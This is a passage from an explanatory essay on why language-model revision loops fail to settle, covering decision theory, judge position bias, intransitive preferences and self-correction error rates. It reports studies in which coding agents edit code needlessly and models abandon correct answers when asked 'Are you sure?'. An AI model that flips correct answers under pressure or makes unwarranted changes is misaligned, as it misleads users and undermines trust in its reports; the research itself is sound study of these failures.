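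### What language models do with Newcomblike questions

Most reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the policy directly, and Bell and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to learners of this kind. Tests of language models are therefore a better guide than those results to how the models behave.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, and other researchers introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies. According to the research group Epoch AI, the set, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent on the first group, where random guessing scores 40 per cent, so the best models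 understand the problems.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably, a trend that Oesterheld and co-authors had already reported. An agent that followed evidential decision theory would avoid the instability in Death in Damascus, but a model that endorses the theory in a questionnaire may not act on it.

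Kundu and colleagues tested how models act by having nine of them play the prisoner's dilemma after telling each one how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When the instructions left similarity out, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, often arguing that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity (70 per cent of the time), but never at 100. The percentages are rough because there were ten samples per setting.

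The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe this reasoning. A strategy shared by both players qualifies if neither would gain by switching, assuming the other would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. When b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b = 1, the players are exact copies and choose whatever is best for both.

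Between these extremes, the definition can produce decision instability. Under a common set of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose b is 0.4. If both players are defecting, switching to cooperation is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect. If both are cooperating, switching to defection is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 from continuing to cooperate. Neither choice is stable, and the only equilibrium is to cooperate with probability 3/7.

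Kundu and colleagues asked for one decision at a time and did not show the model its own choice to reconsider. Each DTBench question also requires only one answer. A model that cooperates in 43 per cent of samples at this similarity could be close to the equilibrium, or it could be reasoning to a different firm conclusion each time. Showing it its previous choice and asking it to decide again would help distinguish these possibilities.

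## Five reasons why a revision loop may not settle

A model that reverses its choice whenever it sees the previous one behaves like the man in Damascus, but perhaps for a different reason. At least five causes can produce this pattern.

| Cause | Why the output changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Each round draws its output afresh from a probability distribution | Rerun one round many times from an identical state |
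| Pressure to change | The prompt treats a revision as the expected result | Offer "no change" as a full option |
| Circular comparisons | The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Compare every pair in both orders |
| Competing processes | Parts of the model favour different answers, and the balance between them shifts | Start from each answer and look for a fixed pull towards one |
| True instability | Settling on an option makes another one better | Hold the environment's response constant |

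Several causes can be at work in the same loop, so a developer may need more than one of the tests.

### Random sampling

A revision loop may not settle because the model samples a new answer at random each round. To test for this when a model reconsiders its answer to a yes-or-no question, a developer can save everything that can influence the next round, then run that round 100 times from the state in which the answer is yes and 100 times from the state in which it is no. If about 60 of the new answers are yes in both cases, the previous answer has no influence, and the loop flips in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of rounds. If yes leads to no 95 times out of 100, and no leads to yes just as often, sampling alone can't explain the flips.

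At zero temperature a model always takes its most likely token, which reduces randomness, but commercial services can still return different outputs for the same input. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade therefore repeated the main experiments in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) three times on identical inputs at zero temperature. They counted every change of answer as a revision, but warn that this measure can't separate a deliberate revision from randomness, a fresh calculation or a change of format. Using a program to extract the answers adds further errors. In a check of 30 cases, a human annotator agreed with the program on 22, and on 28 after the researchers resolved disagreements about answers the program had failed to read.

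### Pressure to change

A loop has no fixed point if its prompt always produces an edit, however good the draft is. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of software bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

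The researchers then varied the instructions and found that explicit permission to abstain helped. When the prompt told the agent to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or abstain, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone rose from 65 to 80.5 per cent. For GPT-5.4 mini it rose from 60.5 to 88.5 per cent. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug, without mentioning that they could abstain, made almost no difference to Sonnet and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's figure to 47.5 per cent. More reasoning effort had no significant effect.

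If a loop stops flipping once the prompt offers "no change" as a full option, the original prompt was probably responsible. But the option can also make a model too passive. In 150 further tasks, an earlier fix was wrong and the agents should have edited the code. The new prompt raised the share of these tasks in which Sonnet abstained from 71 to 81 per cent, and the share for GPT-5.4 mini from 77 to 94 per cent. A developer who uses this test therefore needs both sound drafts and drafts with known faults, to see whether the model has become better at telling them apart or just less willing to act. Wording also matters outside programming. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that a neutral request to reconsider did the least damage to answers about short texts.

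### Comparisons that run in a circle

Suppose a judge ranks three drafts on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A revision loop can cycle if its judge keeps whichever draft wins on most criteria. Suppose draft A beats B on clarity and brevity, B beats C on clarity and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and brevity. If the loop starts with C and the writer proposes B, then A, then C again, the judge accepts every change and the loop is back where it began. It will never end as long as the writer keeps proposing the draft that beats the current one.

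Each criterion ranks the drafts consistently. The circle arises because the judge counts how many criteria favour a draft but ignores by how much. If the judge gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, every draft totals 6, and a loop that accepts only improvements stops at whichever draft it holds. Any fixed rule for adding up fixed scores prevents circles, because the totals can be put in order.

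Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the puzzle to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters take the place of the criteria. It also arises with real measurements. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared AI models on exam subjects by majority vote among three metrics at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length. Circles were widespread when the metrics included efficiency as well as accuracy.

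A judge's preferences can also form a circle if it uses a different criterion for each pair. It might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for accuracy and C to A for brevity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes artificial training data with this structure. Feng, Wang and colleagues call this "situational preference" in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). To test for it, they had a model write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions between the two orders of presentation by 16 per cent and inconsistencies in the overall ranking by 11 per cent. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain part of the problem, but most of it remained.

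### Order effects in model judges

Many judges favour a text because of its position. If a judge favours whichever text comes second and the loop always shows the new draft second, the loop may keep accepting new drafts even if the judge's underlying preferences aren't circular. A test for circular preferences therefore has to present each pair in both orders.

This bias can strongly favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on position. It chose the second text in both orders 794 times, and the first text in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons, and its bias was less one-sided. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31 per cent of the time on average, and 24 per cent of the time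 for the most consistent judge.

The bias matters more when the texts are similar, as successive drafts usually are. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one model.

| Judge | Inconsistent after a swap, easy set | Inconsistent after a swap, hard set |
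|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Human annotators | 15% | 33% |

The human figures aren't directly comparable with the models' figures. Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure measures its disagreement with itself.

Feng and colleagues also calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. The model's verdicts were contradictory for 25 per cent of the 15 pairs when the order was swapped. Each of these pairs needs at least one change, so together they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1. Most of the measured inconsistency therefore comes from the order effect. Circles among the remaining verdicts add little,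 although there could be other circles that the contradictory verdicts make impossible to detect.

### How often judges go in circles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged each judge's preference over both orders of presenting a pair of answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three answers were inconsistent for 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models that wrote the answers were about equally good. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent for 21 to 23 per cent, and over 96 per cent of instructions had at least one comparison where its verdict depended on the order. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when none of its verdicts depended on the order, so position bias can't be the only cause.

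Later results vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers, gives rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Definitions also differ. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts broken ties, in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Broken ties matter for a loop that accepts any draft judged as good as the last, because quality can slip a little at each step without the judge detecting a decline.

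A low average rate of circular preferences can hide a serious problem on particular inputs. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were circular, meaning that the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge choosing at random would produce 25 per cent. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple. The worst case had 17. A revision loop works on one document at a time, so the per-document figures are more relevant to it than the average. Even then, a circle traps the loop only if the writer produces the drafts in it.

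Asking the judge to reason first may not help. Xu and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced position bias but made inconsistent preferences more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for pairwise ranking, where reasoning increased accuracy but also intransitivity, meaning preferences that don't form a consistent ranking. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the average scores avoids circular preferences, for the reason given in the example of the three drafts.

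Averaging over different questions, however, can produce a ranking that the model never follows. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistency. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst with one order and second-mildest with the other. When the researchers averaged over all severities and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have consistent and nearly identical rankings. None of those four rankings matched any that the same model had given in a single set. The researchers read each preference from the first token of the reply, before any written reasoning, so models that deliberate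 first might behave differently.

### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues' explanation combines random sampling with the voting paradox. A model might contain several consistent rankings and draw one of them each time it makes a comparison. If it drew the rankings for clarity, accuracy and brevity equally often, it would prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. Each choice would follow a consistent ranking, but a revision loop could still go from A to C to B and back to A.

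Researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. No single ranking with independent random errors could account for the choices, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. But their test is stricter than a test for circular preferences. If a model prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the test requires it to prefer A to C at least 70 per cent of the time. A model that prefers A to C only 65 per cent of the time fails, although it still prefers A to both B and C more often than not.

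A fixed mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern of choices. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so under any mixture of rankings the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. If a judge affirms each statement 90 per cent of the time, the sum is 2.7, so the judge must be changing its criteria, or the weights it gives them, from pair to pair. Wasson and colleagues tested whether each of 60 sets of choices fit some mixture of rankings, and only 13 did. This doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues, because several rankings can predict choices better than one and still not fit them exactly.

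Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the models, and their statistical rankings may not correspond to distinct processes. The usual sign of competing processes is that the loop tends toward the same answer wherever it starts. For example, if one process recalls a familiar answer and another works out a different one, a developer who starts the loop from each answer in turn will see the familiar one keep returning. In a truly unstable choice, the loop always tends away from its current answer, whichever that is.

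### When settling changes the merits

If the man in Damascus treated the chance that the book lists Aleppo as fixed at 0.66, staying would remain the better choice and he would stop deliberating. Holding the environment's response constant applies the same idea to an AI system. If the system then stops switching between choices, the response was causing the switches; otherwise, the cause lies in the model, the prompt or the judge.

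The same feedback appears in forecasting. Suppose 60 people visit a park when an app forecasts no visitors, and one fewer person comes for each visitor it forecasts. A forecast of 60 then leaves the park empty. After the developer retrains the app on that result, it forecasts 0, and 60 people come. The forecasts keep alternating between 60 and 0, although a forecast of 30 would have been correct. If the developer saves one day's attendance and keeps retraining on it, the forecast settles immediately. The test detects feedback, but it doesn't show that no stable forecast exists.

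Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a stable model as one whose predictions look optimal on the data its own use produces. This closely resembles ratifiability, with retraining in place of deliberation. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining converges if the sensitivity of the data to the model is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the prediction error curves around its minimum and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the park forecasts converge if each forecast visitor deters less than one person. If each deters half a person, the forecasts go from 60 to 30, 45 and 37.5, and approach 40. When the feedback is too strong or the error has the wrong shape, a single stable model may not exist, but a mixture of models can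 still be approximately stable.

Some systems for training agents hold opponents constant. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, test a revised strategy and the current one against the same saved versions of the other agents, and adopt the revision only if its estimated gain is large enough. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs attack each other in a computer's memory. When each new program faced ten earlier opponents instead of one, the number of cycles in which program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A fell by 77 per cent. Both methods make the opponents change less between revisions, but a strategy that beats saved opponents may lose to their next versions.

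Regular alternation between two choices isn't enough to diagnose true instability. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports ten-round games in which 91.5 per cent of agents running a Qwen model and 83.2 per cent of those running a Granite model changed their choice at every opportunity when they couldn't exchange messages. An agent tossing a fair coin would do this on average once in 512 games. One of the four games was Harmony, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so an agent that settles on cooperating has no reason to switch. Both players alternated throughout Harmony in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs, so the payoffs cannot explain the alternation in that game.

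### Does self-revision mirror an unratifiable choice?

The argument for the likeness has three premises.

1. When a model reviews its own answer, that answer plays the part of a decision on which the model has settled.
2. The model changes the answer because another one looks better, given that it has settled on this one.
3. The same would happen whichever answer the model had settled on.

If all three hold, no answer is ratifiable and the loop has nowhere to rest.

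The first premise is only partly true of most loops. An answer in its context gives the model something definite to assess. But Death's book lists where the man will end up, so an early leaning matters only as a sign of his final choice. Similarly, if a predictor forecasts the final version a loop delivers, an early draft matters only as a guide to that version, and the second of ten freely rewritten drafts may be a poor guide to the tenth.

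The second premise requires evidence about why the model changed its answer. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often edited the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. These agents had no reason to think the edited version was better, so they only outwardly resemble the man in Damascus. Random sampling fails the premise for the same reason. Circular comparisons satisfy it in a weaker sense, because another draft does look better to the judge, but it would look better whether or not the model had settled on the current one.

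On a fixed arithmetic question, the third premise fails. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, whether a model leans towards 408 or 398. If the model is usually right, its giving an answer is some evidence for that answer. A user can produce similar flips by replying "that is wrong" every time. If the model trusts the user, 408 looks wrong once the model has given it, and then so does 398. But the evidence comes from the user's replies, and a model that can see the earlier rounds can notice that the user has rejected both answers. Persistent flips on such a question therefore point to one of the other four causes.

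The premise can hold when the payoff depends on a prediction of the model's choice, as it did for Bell and colleagues' learners, or when a model deals with copies of itself. Suppose two copies of a coding agent must each pick one of two tasks, and their work is wasted if they pick the same one. Whichever task an agent settles on, its copy has probably picked it too, so the other task would have been better. As in the Damascus case, evidential decision theory would give the agent no reason to switch.

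Copies don't always create this problem. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, neither choice was stable when the other player had a 0.4 probability of making the same switch. With those payoffs, the instability arises only when that probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. Above 1/2, the players can settle on cooperating. But a general similarity score is a poor measure of this probability. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity on one set of Newcomb-like questions as the share that two agents answered alike, and two agents answering at random would agree on 34 per cent of them.

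A revision loop may also fail to settle because the critic adapts to the writer. Suppose drafts are either plain or ornate, and the critic gives a draft 10 points when it has adapted to the other style but only 2 once it has adapted to the draft's own style. A writer that considers only the current scores will keep switching styles. Unlike the entry in Death's book, the critic's standard changes as an effect of the writer's choice, and causal decision theory takes such effects into account. If the final grade comes after the critic has adapted, either style will end up with 2 points, so a writer that anticipates the adaptation has no reason to switch.

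## Answers that change when a model checks itself

Revision loops are easy to study on questions with a right answer, because a program can grade the answer after every round. Changing an answer to such a question isn't decision instability in the strict sense, but it can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a model that checks itself many times has many chances to make that mistake.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) describes repeated self-checking with two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that one round of checking makes right, and the error-introduction rate is the share of right answers that one round makes wrong. The paper treats every answer as either right or wrong, and answers move between the two at these rates.

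### When another round helps

Let a be the model's accuracy before a round, c the correction rate and e the error-introduction rate. Accuracy after the round is

a' = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c.

The round gains (1 − a)c and loses ae, so accuracy rises only if (1 − a)c is greater than ae. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)e gives Liu and Meng's condition:

c / e > a / (1 − a).

A round of self-checking raises accuracy only if the ratio of the correction rate to the error-introduction rate is greater than the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 75 per cent accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the error-introduction rate, and at 95 per cent more than 19 times. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that at 95 per cent accuracy no correction rate can make up for an error-introduction rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent.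 A more accurate model has less to gain from checking itself and more to lose, because a round can repair only wrong answers and spoil only right ones.

Suppose c is 0.20 and e is 0.05. A model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy reaches 65 per cent after one round, then 68.8 and 71.6 per cent after the next two. Its accuracy approaches the level at which a' equals a, which is c / (c + e) = 0.20 / 0.25, or 80 per cent. A model that starts at 90 per cent falls towards the same level, reaching 87.5 per cent after one round. In both cases, the gap between the model's accuracy and 80 per cent shrinks each round to 1 − c − e = 75 per cent of its previous size. Liu and Meng's condition holds exactly when accuracy is below c / (c + e).

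If each round of self-checking spoils 5 per cent of a model's right answers and corrects 20 per cent of its wrong ones, average accuracy stops changing at 80 per cent, but individual answers keep flipping between right and wrong. At that point, each kind of change affects 4 per cent of all answers, so 8 per cent flip in every round, and about half flip at least once over ten rounds. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated self-correction converges to stable performance, which is compatible with many individual answers still flipping.

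The sum c + e also shows how the previous answer affects the next one. If it has no effect, a right answer is equally likely after a right or a wrong one, so 1 − e equals c and the sum is 1. A sum below 1 means that the model tends to stay in its current state, right or wrong. A sum above 1 means that it tends to switch, and accuracy then overshoots its resting level in each round, much as the incautious man in Damascus overshot even odds.

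### Whether the rates stay constant

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already published a version of this model and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the actual curves. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

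Their loop repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer, so earlier rounds couldn't influence the next one. This makes the model more likely to change its answers at constant rates. Many loops show the model the whole conversation, and the tenth request to reconsider may then have a different effect from the first.

The rates can also mislead because they are averages over questions. Suppose a model always gets three quarters of the questions right and tosses a coin on the rest in every round. Accuracy is 87.5 per cent, the correction rate is 50 per cent and the error-introduction rate is about 7 per cent. If every question had these average rates, 58 per cent of the answers would flip at least once in ten rounds. In fact only about 25 per cent do, and those flip about every second round. One version of Yang and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by giving each question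 its own pair of rates, but it requires sampling every question repeatedly.

Reitich warns against treating the rates as fixed properties of a model. In one of his experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the task was changed only by adding material from a second model to the prompt, Llama broke 100.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models get worse at recognising right answers the longer those answers stay in the correction loop. This may partly be a selection effect. If a right answer stays in the loop only when the model fails to recognise it, answers that the model finds hard to judge will make up a larger share of later rounds.

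### Gains and losses in practice

Early studies disagreed about whether self-correction helps. Madaan and colleagues reported gains from Self-Refine in 2023, but later that year *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, reported a test in which GPT-4's score on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of checking its own work. Reitich's reanalysis shows that these totals don't establish how many answers the model corrected. The round could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of the initial wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones.

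Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the answers known to be wrong, and it then got 195 right. Since this procedure could not change a right answer, it must have corrected exactly four of the nine wrong ones. The procedure requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a user who knew that would often not need the loop. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found that self-correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available. It found no earlier study that had shown success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model.

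Liu and Meng tested seven newer models on the datasets GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An error-introduction rate of about 0.5 per cent separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't.

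A verify-first prompt, which has the model check its existing answer before revising it, lowered GPT-4o-mini's error-introduction rate from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. If 2 per cent is the rate for each round, each round can lower the score by at most 2 points, so the 6.2-point loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the 0.5 per cent boundary, as the two-state model predicts.

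The damage disappeared when Liu and Meng changed the prompt, which is good evidence that the loss came from the model changing correct answers to wrong ones. But 0.2 points is a small gain for the extra computation. Keeping correct answers leaves accuracy roughly where it began unless the model also corrects wrong ones, and Liu and Meng think a higher correction rate probably requires training.

The 0.5 per cent boundary shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because it assumes 95 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent correction rate (0.10 / 19 = 0.0053). On harder questions, where initial accuracy is lower, a loop can spoil a much larger share of right answers and still raise accuracy. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks a mathematical solution by working forwards through it and backwards from its answer. On 1,190 cases, accuracy rose from 45.6 to 65.7 per cent. By the end, the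 system had spoiled 22 right answers (4 per cent of them) and corrected 261 wrong ones (40 per cent).

The method of checking affects both how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it introduces errors. *AMTFV* (2026), which uses tools to help verify mathematical answers, reports a correction rate of 18.4 per cent and an error-introduction rate of 2.8 per cent. At those rates, checking raises accuracy if initial accuracy is below 87 per cent. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a method that verifies the steps of a solution corrected 38.7 per cent of 393 wrong answers, compared with 17.3 per cent for Self-Refine and 10.2 per cent for a simple request to reflect.

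### "Are you sure?"

The clearest evidence that models change their answers when asked to check them comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*. They asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions at zero temperature and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven models were less accurate after the follow-up.

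Zhang and colleagues report accuracy before and after the request, and the share of correct answers that each model changed. The correction rates in the last column follow from those figures.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error-introduction rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34% | 52% |
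| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 59% | 68% |

GPT-4o corrected wrong answers at more than twice the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because 84 per cent of its answers were already right, so the first rate needed to be more than five times the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates add up to 1.27, so the model was more likely to abandon its answer than to keep it, whichever answer it had given. Since the facts in these questions are fixed, the request itself must be what pushes the models to change their answers.

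In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the request in ten-round conversations and counted the changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 81.3 per cent of its answers more than six times. If its first-round rates had stayed constant, only about 7 per cent of the answers would have changed so often. Differences between questions could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the model became more likely to change its answers as the requests accumulated. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the model changed more than six times, it was repeatedly returning to answers it had already given up.

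The researchers used a probe on the smaller models to estimate which answer a model favoured at each layer. In the Llama models, the favoured answer changed more often during self-correction than during the first attempt (14.1 against 8.3 per cent on average). In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" produced almost the same pattern as "You are wrong", so a question the researchers meant to be neutral seems to have worked as a denial.

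When a model overturned a right answer, the words that contributed most to the new answer tended to come from the request to reconsider rather than the original question. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried repeating the question after the request. This reduced the share of right answers overturned from 11.3 to 6.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 58.8 to 52.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also trained the models briefly on a few examples, four for Llama and ten for the OpenAI models, in which a right answer stays unchanged after the request. None of the three models tested overturned a right answer afterwards. A model could achieve this by never changing any answer, so the correction rate matters too. GPT-4o still corrected about 25 per cent of its wrong answers, so it had apparently learned to be selective. The other two had mostly learned to keep their answers, with the correction rate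 falling from 68 per cent to about 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to about 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Self-review hurt performance most when the model had to act instead of answer. In a simulated household with 134 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1 to 14.2 per cent after it reviewed its first attempt and tried again. In one case, a model had put two pillows on a sofa, one after the other, as instructed. On its second try, it planned to carry both at once to save time, which the simulation didn't allow, and it failed.

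### Challenges from a user

A challenge from another person is different in principle, because it can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user objects to 90 per cent of its wrong answers and 30 per cent of its right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is 0.24 / 0.42, or 57 per cent, so the model should keep it. If the user objected to only 10 per cent of right answers, the probability would be 0.08 / 0.26, or 31 per cent, and the model should switch. How far a model should defer to an objection depends on how much more often the user objects to wrong answers than to right ones.

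In the best-known test, the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models perform seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent. Because the challenge followed every answer, it carried no information about which ones were wrong, and the models lost accuracy by treating it as though it did. A model can't tell from one such message whether the user knows better or is asking out of habit, so it has some justification for changing its answer. It doesn't have that justification when the prompt comes from its own developer's loop and makes clear that the check is routine.

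The two prompts have similar internal representations in Llama 3 8B, which suggests that small models, at least, may not distinguish a self-check from a user's challenge. If so, whether the designer intends a prompt as one or the other has little effect on the answer.

### Fixed options and open answers

A model that chooses from a list might be expected to change its answer less often than one that writes its answer freely, because it has fewer alternatives. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, using two sets of questions that each come in multiple-choice and open-ended forms. One set asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other asks factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Six models answered each question and then reviewed their earlier responses up to five times.

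When the questions were open-ended, the models changed their answers often. Early changes tended to be improvements, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When the models chose from fixed options, they rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the persistence of wrong answers to "logit inertia", meaning that the model has given the right option so little weight that later reasoning rarely makes it the top choice.

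The effect on accuracy was small in both formats. Averaged over the six models, with the plainest prompt, five rounds of review raised accuracy on fixed options by 1.7 points for the pronoun questions and 4.4 points for the factual ones. On open answers, accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the pronoun questions and fell by 0.7 points for the factual ones. Individual models changed more, with Qwen2.5-3B falling from 81 to 68 per cent on open factual questions. A model judged the open answers, so some of the apparent flips may be changes in its verdict on answers that meant the same thing.

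These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models constantly flipped their answers to yes-or-no questions, since yes and no are also fixed options. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. It overturned most of its right answers when Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was sure, but its accuracy on Rahmani and colleagues' factual questions with fixed options rose from 53 to 58 per cent after one review. The two studies used different questions, but they also worded the request differently. Rahmani and colleagues told the model to review its previous responses and give a final answer, which doesn't imply that anything is wrong. The wording of the request may therefore matter more than the number of options.

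The two-state model tracks only whether each answer is right or wrong, so its two rates understate how often answers change on questions with more than two possible answers. For example, when asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama 3.1 8B chose option B, switched to D, stayed there for four rounds, and moved to the right answer, A, in the last round. The two-state model counts this as a single change, from wrong to right, because B and D were both wrong.

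### Following one answer through many rounds

A test that compares answers before and after a single revision can't detect a model cycling between answers, and neither can average accuracy, even over many rounds.

| Study | Revisions | What the researchers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | 1 | Each answer, before and after |
| Zhang and colleagues, long conversations | up to 10 | Number of changes to each answer |
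| Yang and colleagues | 5 | Average accuracy |
| Rahmani and colleagues | 5 | Accuracy and flips in each round |
| *BiVerify* | several | Whether each answer was right at each stage |

The FlipFlop experiment and Huang and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 also cover one revision. None of these designs records a model changing its answer within a single train of reasoning.

In *BiVerify*, 288 wrong answers became right at least once. Of these, 248 stayed right, 13 became wrong again but recovered, and 27 ended up wrong. So about 14 per cent of the corrected answers became wrong again at some point. That rate is modest, and one return to a wrong answer isn't a cycle. *CyberCorrect* (2026) proposes that researchers report an oscillation rate and an overshoot rate as well as final accuracy, which would make such reversals visible in ordinary evaluations.

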